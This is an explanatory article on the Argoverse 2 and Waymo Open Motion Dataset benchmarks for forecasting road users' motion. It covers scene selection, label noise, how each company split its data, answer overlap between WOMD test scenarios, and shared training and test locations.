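# Argoverse 2 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset as benchmarks: hidden test sets, shared metrics and what the competition format measures

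## The forecasting task and the two datasets

Argoverse 2 (AV2) and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD) are public collections of recorded street traffic. Researchers use them to train and rank motion forecasting models, which predict where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. AV2 comes from Argo AI and WOMD from Waymo, both American companies that built self-driving cars. Each company published most of its recordings whole and withheld the endings of the rest, so that outsiders could test a model on futures its developers had never seen. The AV2 team has since published the endings it withheld, but Waymo has not.

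Waymo (2025) reports that more than 53,000 researchers use its open data and that more than 4,000 papers cite the data or use them as a benchmark. Both counts also cover Waymo's camera and lidar recordings, so the numbers for forecasting alone are smaller.

### What a model receives and returns

A self-driving car plans its path several seconds ahead, and whether that path is safe depends on where other road users will be by then. Waymo (2021) gives the examples of a pedestrian who may be about to cross and a car that is either parked or about to pull out. In a typical system, software finds the road users in data from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and tracks them over time. A forecasting model extends those tracks into the future, and a planner then picks the car's path. *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the forecasts as the planner's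 primary input. A wrong forecast can therefore make the car brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should.

Both benchmarks test only the forecasting stage. The basic input is a scenario, which is a short recording of the road users around the recording car, with a map of the area. According to Argoverse's *Motion Forecasting*, an AV2 track gives an object's type, such as bus or cyclist, and its position on the ground plane, heading and velocity for each tenth of a second in which the recording car could observe it. An average AV2 scenario has 73 tracks.

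The AV2 map records the edges of every lane, the type of paint on them, the lanes that each lane leads into, and the pedestrian crossings. These details help because people tend to follow them. For example, Argoverse's *Overview* points out that drivers are more likely to change lanes where the boundary is dashed. WOMD has a similar map with stop signs and speed bumps, and Waymo's *Motion* also lists the state of the traffic lights at each time step. The map attributes that Wilson and colleagues list for AV2 don't include traffic lights, so a model using that dataset can infer a red light only from the behaviour of the cars ahead.

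*Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the input as a set of four elements: the past states of the agents of interest, the past states of surrounding agents, the map, and any other useful information, such as the self-driving car's planned path. The output for one agent is a list of future positions (x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T), where T is the number of time steps. In AV2, T is 60, or ten positions a second for six seconds.

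Models for these benchmarks return K such lists, called modes, for each agent, with a confidence for each mode. K is usually 6, so a full AV2 forecast for one car consists of 360 positions and six confidences. An agent whose forecast counts towards the score is called a focal agent.

### One junction, two possible futures

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, in a lane that allows it to go straight on or turn left. It has not yet slowed down or moved over, and the two choices are equally likely. If it goes straight on, it will be 48 metres ahead after six seconds. If it turns, it will slow down and end up 20 metres ahead and 16 metres to the left. The two end points are about 32 metres apart.

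A model that can give only one prediction does poorly here. If it always predicts straight on, its final error is zero half the time and 32 metres the other half. Developers often train models to minimise the average squared error, and the single prediction that does this is the midpoint, 34 metres ahead and 8 metres to the left. It cuts the expected squared error from 520 to 260 square metres, but it is 16 metres from both possible outcomes. On an ordinary two-lane street, it is also beyond the junction and off the carriageway.

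With several modes, the model can predict one future along each road and give each a confidence of 0.5. It can use the remaining four modes for variations, such as stopping at the line or turning more slowly.

The recording still shows only one outcome. If the car went straight on, that track is the ground truth, and the basic distance measures compare it with the closest mode and ignore the others. Including a left turn as another mode therefore doesn't worsen the model's score on those measures. But the recording contains no evidence about whether a left turn was likely, and a sensible alternative has the same effect on the score as an absurd one unless the metric also takes account of the confidences.

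In early AV2 results, final errors were much lower with six modes than with one. Wilson and colleagues tested WIMP, a neural network from 2020, on vehicles in a preliminary version of the dataset. Its average final error was 7.71 metres with one mode and 2.90 metres with six. In the same test, assuming that vehicles would keep the same velocity gave an average error of 17.44 metres. Wilson and colleagues attributed the poor single-mode results to the many junction scenes they had deliberately selected. BANet, which won the 2022 competition, had errors of 4.61 metres with one mode and 1.36 metres with six on the leaderboard that December. Part of the drop is automatic, since the best of six guesses cannot be further off than the first of them.

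Suppose a car at a junction wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, and each is equally likely to go first. Marginal prediction forecasts each agent separately, so the probability of any pair of futures s₁ and s₂ is the product p(s₁)p(s₂). This gives a 25% chance that both cars enter the junction at once and a 25% chance that both wait. Joint prediction estimates p(s₁, s₂) directly and can put nearly all the probability on the two outcomes in which one car yields. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced WOMD, argues that merges, lane changes and turns across oncoming traffic call for joint prediction. Both benchmarks have a separate ranking for joint prediction.

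### The datasets side by side

The AV2 figures below come from Wilson and colleagues and Argoverse's pages. The WOMD figures come from Ettinger and colleagues, Waymo's *Motion*, and Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, which gives the rules of the main WOMD competition.

| | AV2 | WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | 103,354 segments of 20 s, cut into overlapping scenarios of 9.1 s |
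| Total time | 763 hours | 574 hours |
| Cities | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | Detroit, Los Angeles, Mountain View, Phoenix, San Francisco, Seattle |
| Distinct road | 2,220 km (paper) or 2,110 km (website) | 1,750 km |
| Observed time | 5 s | about 1 s |
| Predicted time | 6 s | 8 s |
| Object types | 10, of which 5 are moving types that count for scoring | 3: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists |
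| Scored agents per scenario | 1; several in the multi-agent version | up to 8; 2 in the interactive version |
| Main ranking metric | brier-minFDE (lower is better) | soft mAP (higher is better) |
| Test futures, December 2026 | public | withheld |

In the first row, AV2's 763 hours come from 250,000 non-overlapping scenarios of 11 seconds each, and WOMD's 574 hours come from 103,354 full segments of 20 seconds each. In their own comparison of the two datasets, Wilson and colleagues list 104,000 Waymo "scenarios" with a duration of 9.1 seconds, which would total only 263 hours. They paired the number of full segments with the length of the shorter scenarios that Waymo cuts from them.

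The time spans matter more for what a score means. If the car at the junction is travelling at 8 metres per second, an AV2 model has 40 metres of its approach, enough to show whether the driver has been easing off. A WOMD model has about 8 metres and must forecast two seconds further, though it may also have the traffic light's state. A two-metre error therefore means something different on each dataset, and the two rankings also use different metrics. The main AV2 metric, brier-minFDE, takes the final distance error of the closest mode and adds a penalty if the model gave that mode low confidence. WOMD uses Soft mAP, a precision-recall score of the kind common in object detection.

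Both companies searched their driving logs for interesting situations and left out most of the uneventful driving. All the cities are in the United States, and both datasets include Detroit.

### Where the datasets come from

Argo AI released the first Argoverse in June 2019 with data from Miami and Pittsburgh, according to Argoverse's *Overview* of the dataset. Its forecasting part had 324,557 five-second scenarios by Argoverse's count, each requiring a three-second forecast of one vehicle. Wilson and colleagues describe it as the first self-driving dataset for motion prediction, with tracks of road users instead of raw sensor data. They also report that the best final error on its leaderboard had barely improved since early 2020. For Argoverse 2, they doubled the forecast to six seconds and scored five types of road user instead of one. They wanted the task to be hard enough to occupy researchers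 for a few years without discouraging them. Argo AI recorded the new data in 2020 and 2021 and released them in March 2022.

Waymo opened its own dataset in August 2019 with camera and lidar recordings, and added the motion data in March 2021. With the motion data, it announced competitions in single-agent and joint forecasting, each with a first prize of $15,000. Waymo's *About* dates the latest version of WOMD to October 2025, which added the routes the recording car could have taken. There is no formal competition in 2026, but Waymo's *Challenges* describes the leaderboards as "fully active" and invites researchers to keep submitting.

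AV2 has had a less settled history because Argo AI has closed. The Argoverse team continues without it, and includes researchers at Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon, which helped create the first Argoverse, as well as several former colleagues now at Latitude AI. The team still runs competitions. Argoverse's *AV2 2026 Scene Flow Challenge Announcement* (2026) concerns a related problem, estimating how each point in a lidar scan moves.

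For forecasting, however, the Argoverse team has released the AV2 test futures, explaining on its website that "we are moving away from hosted servers". *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026), for example, uses the futures of all 24,984 test scenarios, downloaded on 26 October 2026. Anyone can now score an AV2 model on their own computer, but readers of a new AV2 result can no longer assume that the developers could not have looked at the test futures.

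### Withheld scenes and unfamiliar scenes

Both benchmarks use what KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) calls the common task framework. Everyone gets the same development data and follows the same evaluation protocol, while the organisers hold back test data and publish the results on a leaderboard. *Making Progress Measurable*, in which a driving-research group introduces its own competition, traces the framework's use in vision, speech and language research back to the 1980s.

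The organisers divide the scenarios into training, validation and test splits. Developers fit the model's parameters on the training split and use the validation split for choices that training does not settle, such as when to stop or which of two designs to keep. The test split is for the final measurement, which is no longer valid if a developer has let that split influence any earlier choice. Argo AI divided AV2 at random, with 80% of scenarios for training and 10% each for validation and test. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) gives the exact counts as 199,908, 24,988 and 24,984. Waymo's proportions are 70%, 15% and 15%.

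A random division guards against memorisation, because a model that had only stored its training tracks would do badly on new ones. But the test is still in-distribution, because the test scenes come from the same cities and the same fleet of cars as the training scenes, and the organisers selected and processed them in the same way. An out-of-distribution test uses scenes that differ systematically from the training scenes, for instance because another company recorded them in another country. *COTTA* (2026) includes one, in which a model trained on AV2 forecasts traffic in a dataset from ETRI, a South Korean research institute, with no further training. In other parts of the study, the model first trains on some of the ETRI data, so those tests no longer measure how well it forecasts unfamiliar traffic.

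Wilson and colleagues trained one version of WIMP on AV2 and another on the first Argoverse, then tested both on AV2 with six modes. The version trained on AV2 had an average final error of 2.91 metres and the other 6.82 metres, 2.3 times as much. Some of that gap comes from the length of the forecast, because the second version had learned to forecast three seconds ahead and now had to forecast six. Over three seconds, its error was 1.88 metres on AV2 and 1.14 metres on test scenes from its own dataset. Unfamiliar streets may explain this smaller rise, but AV2's scenes may also be harder for any model, wherever it was trained.

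A model generalises if it does well on scenes outside its training data, whether they are of the same kind or a different kind. A good score on a random test split is direct evidence that a model can handle more scenes of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that it can handle other kinds. *CAMNet* (2025), which pairs AV2 with data from Modena in Italy, notes that roads outside the United States can differ heavily from those in AV2. Waymo tells users that its data are for research and "not for evaluation of any real-life performance of any vehicle". This limit matters because forecasting is meant to help a car drive, and a car will meet streets that no dataset contains.

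## Choosing and labelling the traffic scenes

Ettinger and colleagues describe cars going straight at a constant speed as the common case in driving. Their motion is easy to forecast, so a test on randomly chosen recordings would mostly measure how well models extend a straight line.

Such a test can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test cars go straight at a steady speed and 50 turn or brake. Model A has an average error of 0.5 metres on the steady cars and 10 metres on the others, while model B has 0.3 and 13 metres. Over all 1,000 cars, A averages 0.98 metres and B 0.94 metres, so B ranks higher although it is worse at the turns and stops that matter most to a planner. If half the cars turn or brake, A averages 5.25 metres and B 6.65 metres, so A ranks higher.

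This is why both companies selected their scenes. Argo AI had already done so for its first dataset, searching a thousand hours of fleet logs for varied tracks, according to *Argoverse* (2019).

### How Argo AI chose scenes for AV2

Wilson and colleagues write in their design principles for AV2 that "much of driving is boring". They wanted to encourage methods that keep a car safe in rare events, even if those methods do no better in easy driving. They aimed for a middle level of difficulty, which they call a "Goldilocks zone", and suggest that later releases could make the task harder again by giving models a shorter history and having them predict further ahead.

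Wilson and colleagues also kept the forecasting data to a 58 GB download, compared with 1.4 TB for WOMD, so that university groups could work with it. They used six cities because traffic differs between them. Motorcycles and mopeds, for example, are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit.

The search started from fleet logs that already carried tags for interesting or hard-to-forecast events. The team trimmed each log to 30 seconds and ran a program that scored every track in five respects:

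- Object category: types other than ordinary vehicles score higher, so that there are enough examples of rare ones such as motorcycles.
- Kinematics: sharp turns, hard braking and strong acceleration score higher.
- Map complexity: lane changes, paths through junctions and other complicated routes through the lane network score higher.
- Social context: tracks that pass through a dense group of other road users score higher.
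- Relation to the recording car: tracks that cross the recording car's intended route score higher.

Wilson and colleagues describe these rules in words and give no weights, so a reader can't recompute a track's total.

The program then cut at most two non-overlapping 11-second windows from each log. A window qualified only if the recording car had observed at least one candidate track for the full 11 seconds. The highest-scoring of these tracks became the focal agent. Any other fully observed track within 30 metres of the recording car counts in the multi-agent version of the test.

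A car that turns left across the recording car's route scores well for its turn, its path through the junction and its effect on the recording car. But if a bus hides it for the last second, it can't be the focal agent, and the program moves on to the next-best candidate. Requiring the focal agent to be visible throughout guarantees ground truth for all 60 future time steps. It also excludes pedestrians who step out from behind a parked van, although a self-driving car on the road has to forecast their movements too.

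Most focal agents are ordinary vehicles, despite the preference for rare types. Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, counted 175,602 vehicles, 14,417 pedestrians and 2,995 cyclists among the focal agents of the 199,908 training scenarios. Cyclists are the focal agent in only 1.5% of these scenarios.

### How Waymo chose scenes for WOMD

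Waymo looked for pairs of road users that affect each other. Its researchers wrote simple conditions by hand, such as one agent changing lanes at a given time, or two agents crossing paths with a certain time gap and difference in heading. They combined these conditions into database queries and ran them on a collection of driving data that Ettinger and colleagues describe as orders of magnitude larger than the published dataset.

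A query for a left turn across oncoming traffic, for instance, could specify one car turning left, another approaching from the opposite direction, and paths that cross less than three seconds apart. Waymo's searches covered nine kinds of interaction: merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, left turns at intersections, right turns at intersections, vehicle-pedestrian encounters, vehicle-cyclist encounters, close proximity, and high acceleration.

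Waymo labelled the interacting pair in each 20-second segment and placed the interaction near the 10-second mark. In the interactive version of the test, scenarios start 4, 5 or 6 seconds into the segment. The model is given about 1 second of observation and must forecast the motion of both members of the pair, with the interaction 3 to 5 seconds away. In the interactive validation set, 77.5% of the pairs are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist.

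The standard version requires predictions for up to eight agents per scenario, including at least two of each type where the scene has them. In choosing these agents, Waymo also favoured those that don't move in a straight line or at constant velocity. A car that drives straight ahead at a steady speed is therefore less likely to count towards the score than one that brakes in the same scene.

WOMD has no equivalent of AV2's full-observation rule. When Yao took five-second pieces of the tracks that WOMD models must forecast, 19% of the vehicle pieces contained positions that Waymo had flagged as invalid, usually because something blocked the view or the agent was out of range. The share was 24% for cyclists and 32% for pedestrians.

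Researchers have since begun to automate writing such searches. *RefAV* (2025) introduces 10,000 plain-language descriptions of driving scenes and uses a language model to turn each one into a program that combines basic conditions. Existing vision-language models, which process images and text together, performed poorly when given the task directly.

### Evidence that the selected scenes are harder

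Both teams tested a constant-velocity baseline. Its final error was 17.44 metres on AV2 vehicles and 7.89 metres on the first Argoverse, but the difference is weak evidence about scene selection because the AV2 forecast is twice as long. Doubling the time doubles the error if a car's speed differs from the assumed speed by a fixed amount, and quadruples it if the car brakes steadily throughout.

The rank of the constant-velocity baseline is more informative. On the first Argoverse, it did slightly better than a method that used the map and copied the most similar past tracks, which had an error of 8.12 metres. On AV2, the map-based method did better than constant velocity, with an error of 15.51 metres, and a simple recurrent neural network reached 8.28 metres. Wilson and colleagues also ran the neural network WIMP on the AV2 test scenarios and found that it missed more often when the focal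 agent had a higher interestingness score. This result is better evidence for the scoring program because all the scenes had the same forecast length.

On WOMD's standard validation set, a constant-velocity baseline had an average error over eight seconds of 11.0 metres for vehicles, 4.17 metres for cyclists and 1.55 metres for pedestrians. Ettinger and colleagues' best neural network reduced the vehicle error to 1.34 metres, though it predicted six trajectories per vehicle and the baseline only one. The 11.0 metres is an average over all time steps, so it should be compared with AV2's average of 7.75 metres over six seconds, not with its final-position error of 17.44 metres. Neither team reports the baseline's error on a random sample of the driving it recorded, which would show how much harder the selected scenes are to predict.

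Ettinger and colleagues tested the interactive selection more directly. They trained a model to forecast agent B's motion both with and without agent A's actual future motion as input. If A has no influence on B, the two forecasts should be the same. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

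As a simplified example, suppose the model treats time steps as independent and gives each forecast position a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ = 1 metre. If knowing A's future shifts B's expected position by d = 2 metres at one time step, that step adds d²/(2σ²) = 2 to the divergence. Five such steps add 10.

In the interactive validation set, 73% of pairs had a divergence above 10, compared with 48% in the standard set. The shares with a divergence above 50 were 45% and 28%. Using the queries yielded more interaction, but the standard set also has a lot, and about a quarter of the pairs in the interactive set had a divergence of 10 or less.

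A simpler check gave a smaller difference between the standard and interactive sets. Ettinger and colleagues counted how often a constant-velocity forecast would make an agent overlap with another road user. This happened for 38.4% of vehicles in the standard set and 44.2% in the interactive set. The figures for pedestrians were almost equal, at 29.8% and 30.6%.

### What selection costs

A benchmark score is an average over the selected scenes. Converting it to an average for ordinary driving requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs on the road and how likely the search was to keep it, but neither team published those probabilities.

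Selection also changes how likely each future appears to be, because both searches used what the agents did next. Suppose 80 of every 100 cars approaching a junction go straight on and 20 turn. If the search keeps every turning car but only a quarter of the others, the dataset has 20 of each. A model trained on it will learn to give a turn a probability of 50%, although only 20% of cars on the road turn there. The test scenes have the same bias, so a model that predicts 50% would score better on them than one that predicts the correct 20%.

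A lower average error does not mean a lower risk. In an early AV2 test without the map, the method that copies similar past tracks had a final error with six modes of 1.31 metres for pedestrians and 5.87 metres for vehicles. The pedestrian error is small because pedestrians move slowly. Wilson and colleagues warn that a small error on a pedestrian can matter more than a large one on a vehicle, and say the field needs metrics that reflect this.

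### Automatic labels and their errors

The ground truth in both datasets is an estimate made by software, which located the road users and linked their positions into tracks. Labelling hundreds of hours of traffic by hand would have been too expensive.

Waymo used an offboard system, which runs after the drive on powerful computers. It works in three steps:

1. A detector finds objects in each lidar scan.
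2. A tracker links the detections of each object over time.
3. A neural network takes all the scans of one object and refines its position, size and heading in every frame.

This system can use later scans to correct earlier positions, which software in a moving car can't do. The past tracks that WOMD models receive are therefore cleaner than those a car would have while driving.

To check the system, Ettinger and colleagues had three more people relabel five recordings that already had human labels. The automatic labels differed from the original ones by about as much as the new human labels did. A standard detector with the same tracker had clearly larger errors. Comparing the system with human labellers was the right test, though it covered only five recordings.

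AV2's tracks come from a tracking algorithm, and Wilson and colleagues describe its errors as typical of a real-time method. The team removed short-lived tracks, smoothed the positions and resampled them at exactly ten per second. They left the remaining errors in and expect a good forecasting model to cope with them.

Label errors limit how low an error score can go. *An Empirical Bayes Analysis of Object Trajectory Representation Models* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2022) splits the measured error into three parts: noise in the recorded positions, error from the way a model represents a track, and error in the forecast. A model that outputs a plain list of positions has no representation error, but even a perfect forecast of a car's true path would differ from the recording by the noise.

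None of the datasets comes with a stated noise level, so Yao and colleagues estimated it by fitting smooth curves to the tracks and calculating how widely the recorded positions scatter around them. In their model, the noise for a vehicle at distance r from the recording car has a constant part σ_c, a part σ_r along the line of sight that grows with distance, and an angular part σ_α. The typical position error is then √(σ_r² + r²σ_α² + 2σ_c²). The table shows this error for a vehicle 20 metres away, calculated from their estimates. The last row, from Yao's dissertation, gives the share of five-second vehicle tracks with physically implausible motion, leaving out positions that Waymo had already flagged.

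| | First Argoverse | AV2 | WOMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise σ_c | 0.161 m | 0.044 m | 0.017 m |
| Line-of-sight noise σ_r at 20 m | 0.176 m | 0.062 m | 0.027 m |
| Angular noise σ_α | 0.001 rad | 0.0006 rad | 0.0003 rad |
| Typical position error at 20 m | 0.29 m | 0.09 m | 0.04 m |
| Implausible vehicle tracks | 6.81% | 0.86% | 0.05% |

These amounts are small next to the errors of forecasting models. BANet, the 2022 AV2 winner, had an average error of 0.71 metres with six modes. If noise and forecast error are independent, their squares roughly add, so removing 0.09 metres of noise would lower BANet's error only to about 0.70 metres. Noise was a bigger problem on the first Argoverse. *PrognoseNet* (2020) estimated it at 0.46 metres and treated that as the lowest average error a model could reach.

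Tracking failures occasionally corrupt the labels. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) shows a case from the first Argoverse in which the ground truth suddenly jumps from one car to its neighbour. A model that forecasts only smooth, drivable paths gets a worse score for such a scene, although its forecast is more realistic than the label. If one track in a hundred jumps to a car 5 metres away, a perfect model still has an average final error of 5 centimetres. Differences in noise and selection between the datasets can also affect how well a model trained on one performs on the other.

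Yao and colleagues' method treats the noise at each time step as independent, so it detects jitter but not errors that vary smoothly. If the labelling software turned a sudden stop into a gentle one, the method would not detect the error.

### Comparing WOMD with independently measured traffic

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, looked for such errors using an outside source. In January 2023 they used a helicopter with an 8K camera to film driverless taxis around Phoenix and nearby Chandler. They extracted the tracks of the taxis and the surrounding traffic from the video, and measured the errors in these tracks against positions they had marked by hand. They then compared three kinds of behaviour in the tracks with those in WOMD.

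At traffic lights, they measured headways, the times between successive cars setting off when the light turns green. For human drivers following other human drivers, the 110 headways from Phoenix did not differ significantly from the 1,788 in WOMD (p = 0.125). The result was similar for humans following a driverless car, though there were only 10 Phoenix cases. When driverless cars followed humans, the Phoenix headways were close to 2 seconds, shorter than any in WOMD, but there were only seven of them.

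Zhang and colleagues also compared human drivers in WOMD with measurements from three US intersections that Lin and Thomas published in 2005. The second car in the queue had a headway of 2.89 seconds in WOMD and 2.31 seconds in the older data. WOMD headways were longer at every position from second to sixth, by 0.16 to 0.58 seconds, and all differences were significant.

For braking, the researchers compared 38 stops behind another vehicle in Phoenix with 775 in WOMD. After correcting for the errors in the helicopter data, they calculated how much each pair of stops differed in gap, speed and relative speed. Phoenix stops differed more from WOMD stops than WOMD stops differed from one another, and none of 5,000 random reshuffles produced as large a difference. A similar test on 13 Phoenix lane changes and 200 from WOMD gave p = 0.0086. Both tests probably overstate the certainty, because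 the researchers shuffled the pairwise differences as if they were independent, even though the 29,450 differences between Phoenix and WOMD stops all involve the same 38 Phoenix stops.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WOMD has too few short headways and sharp decelerations. They suspect that offboard processing smooths away abrupt movements, but they say they can't separate this effect from other causes with their data. Waymo recorded its scenes before 2021, in six cities and with different sensors. Driverless cars have changed since then.

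Smoothing probably doesn't explain the longer headways. A car moving at 5 metres per second covers 2.9 metres in 0.58 seconds, far more than any plausible error in its labelled position. Differences between the intersections, or Waymo's preference for scenes with conflicts, seem more likely explanations. Smoothing could explain gentler braking, since a shift of a few centimetres between frames can greatly change the calculated deceleration. It would have much less effect on a forecasting score, which depends on positions.

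Yan and colleagues (2026), cited in the study, found that 71.7% of the traffic-light states in WOMD's raw data were unknown or missing. A WOMD model must therefore often infer a red light from the surrounding traffic, as an AV2 model always must.

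## Splitting the data, hiding the answers and accepting submissions

After selecting and labelling their scenes, Argo AI and Waymo had to decide which ones to hold back for testing. How they divided the data affects how unfamiliar the test scenes are. If a company puts half of a drive in the training split and the other half in the test split, the training data may show the same street, the same cars and even how the test scene ends.

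### How each company divided its scenes

Wilson and colleagues divided AV2's data randomly 80/10/10 to make the training split as large as possible while leaving enough varied scenes for accurate testing. A 30-second log can supply two scenarios that don't overlap in time, but the paper doesn't say whether both were put in the same split.

If every log supplied two scenarios and Argo AI assigned each one to a split separately, about 80% of the test scenarios, or 20,000, would have a partner from the same log in the training split. The gap between partners could be no longer than 8 seconds, because two 11-second scenarios take up 22 of the log's 30 seconds. If the training scenario came immediately after the test scenario, a car visible in both would start the training scenario almost exactly where it ended the test scenario, and a forecast has to match that end point.

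If Argo AI assigned whole logs to each split, no test scenario shares a log with a training scenario. Wilson and colleagues describe random splits of scenarios, which suggests but doesn't establish that Argo AI assigned each scenario separately. They also say that users can recover how scenarios relate in space, so a researcher could check by looking for cars whose tracks continue from a test scenario into a training one.

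Waymo keeps all the data from a drive in the same split. Ettinger and colleagues combined the recording date and the car's ID into one string of text and put it through a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Suppose the string for car 17 on 14 March gives 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first 70% of the scale is assigned to training, so everything car 17 recorded that day goes into the training split. The string for 15 March might give 0.91, which would put that day's recordings in the test split.

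This rule prevents a model from training on the seconds that the same car recorded just before or after a test scene. But car 17 can still pass the same junction on both days. Two Waymo cars' recordings of the same traffic on the same day could also end up in different splits, because the cars' IDs differ.

The table shows what a test scene can have in common with the training scenes under each rule.

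| | AV2 | WOMD |
|---|---|---|
| Same seconds of one car's recording | no | no |
| Same drive | not stated | no |
| Same junction | yes | yes |
| Same city | yes | yes |
| Recording cars | same fleet | same fleet, including the same car on another day |
| Source of the tracks | same tracker and smoothing | same offboard labelling system |
| Scene selection | same scoring program | same database queries |

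According to Argoverse's *Introduction*, all AV2 data come from identical Ford Fusion Hybrids, each with two lidar sensors and nine cameras. The maps use the same format in every split.

Using the same labelling system for the training and test tracks can hide errors. If the system makes sudden stops look gentler in both, a model that learns to forecast gentle stops scores better than one that forecasts the stops drivers actually made.

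### Overlapping test scenarios in WOMD

Waymo cut three standard test scenarios from each 20-second segment, starting at 0, 5 and 10 seconds. Each scenario has 10 past time steps, the current one and 80 future ones. The server scores forecasts for 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead. The next table gives the time of each scored forecast, counted from the start of the segment.

| Scenario starts at | History released | 3-second forecast | 5-second forecast | 8-second forecast |
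|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0–1 s | 4 s | 6 s | 9 s |
| 5 s | 5–6 s | 9 s | 11 s | 14 s |
| 10 s | 10–11 s | 14 s | 16 s | 19 s |

In the scenario that starts at 5 seconds, the history ends 6 seconds into the segment, exactly when the first scenario's 5-second forecast ends. The released test files therefore contain the answer to that forecast for any car tracked in both scenarios. In the same way, the last scenario's history contains the answer to the middle scenario's 5-second forecast.

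For example, a car is approaching a red light at 8 metres per second when the first scenario's history ends. The next scenario shows it standing at the stop line four seconds later. Anyone who connects the two files knows where the car stopped. The files don't include its positions at 4 and 9 seconds, but the known positions before and after those times leave little room for error.

The interactive test scenarios add to the overlap. When one starts 4 seconds into a segment, its first position is the answer at 3 seconds for the standard scenario that starts at 0.

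These overlaps follow from the start times that Ettinger and colleagues list, but their existence doesn't show that anyone has exploited them. To do so, an entrant would first have to work out which scenarios belong together, perhaps by matching lanes and parked cars. A model that handles one scenario at a time gains nothing from the overlaps.

Using one standard scenario per segment would have avoided the problem but reduced the standard test set from roughly 46,500 scenarios to 15,500. The overlap also makes scores on scenarios from the same segment dependent on each other, which affects how precisely two entries can be separated on the leaderboard. Waymo took seven scenarios from each segment in the training split, where overlap is harmless because developers already have the whole recordings.

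### Streets that appear in both training and test

Wilson and colleagues state in AV2's datasheet that "many forecasting scenarios may take place in the same intersection". A rough calculation suggests that this is common. If the recording cars averaged 5 metres per second, AV2's training scenarios cover about 11,000 km of driving on 2,220 km of distinct road, an average of about five passes over each stretch. The same calculation gives about four passes for WOMD. The passes are surely uneven, so these averages can't be used to work out what share of test scenes are on streets that also appear in the training data.

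Researchers have measured that share for a different part of AV2, the Sensor Dataset, a set of 1,000 camera and lidar recordings. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja and colleagues, 2023) found that 45.0% of the dataset's validation samples and 41.9% of its test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, 2024) reports an overlap of 54%.

Training and test locations probably overlap more in the forecasting data than in the Sensor Dataset. Both come from the same six cities, but the forecasting training split contains about 610 hours of driving, compared with 3 hours in the Sensor Dataset's. More driving in a city makes it more likely that a car has already passed any given test location.

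Lilja and colleagues studied online mapping, in which a model draws the local road layout from camera and lidar data. When they re-split the recordings so that the training and test sets covered separate areas, some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, on a scale of 100. Some earlier conclusions about which designs work best also changed. They explain that the original splits were meant for tasks such as object detection, where it is enough that the same vehicle doesn't appear in the same position in both sets. They list the first Argoverse as geographically split, but not AV2 or Waymo's data.

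A mapping model can benefit directly from having seen a street in training, because the street's layout is what it has to predict. Forecasting models receive the layout as input, so they have less to gain from remembering it. Planning a car's path is closer to forecasting. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) tested the effect on planning using NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes. In NAVSIMv1, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

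They trained each planner once on the original split and once on a split with separate areas, in which the overlap was 0.2%. They tested each version on the test set from its own split, and also tested both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the original split's training data might have included other drives through the same places. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a planned path leaves the road or comes too close to something.

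| Planner | Input | Change on its own test | Change on the same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | cameras and lidar | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| LTF | cameras | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | cameras | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | the car's own motion only | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The first comparison hides most of the effect because the two tests differ in difficulty. Ego-MLP can't recognise a place, yet its score went up by 2.3 points. On identical scenes, every planner that uses sensors lost more than Ego-MLP did.

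As expected, DiffusionDrive lost more where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction (6.9 points) than elsewhere (0.7 points). The four planners ranked in the same order as before, but DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3.

A study by Löwens and colleagues, which Poh and colleagues discuss, found contrary evidence. Removing Pittsburgh from the training data did not lower DrivoR's score in a test that partly used computer-rendered versions of the scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and LTF. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so part of the drop there is unrelated to recognising streets.

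A forecasting model would probably lose less performance than these planners. Nearly half of DiffusionDrive's loss came from paths that left the road by at least half a metre, and a forecasting model has the road's edges in its input. But it can still memorise how people behave at a particular place, such as which exit most drivers take or where pedestrians cross between the marked crossings.

Even this could affect a ranking. Suppose 80% of drivers turn right at a junction and the rest go straight on, and two models each have an accurate mode for both options. The confidence penalty in AV2's main metric is (1 − p)², where p is the confidence in the closest mode. A model that has learned the 80/20 split from training data for that junction gives the right turn a confidence of 0.8, so its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. A model trained without data from the junction that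 gives each option 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.25.

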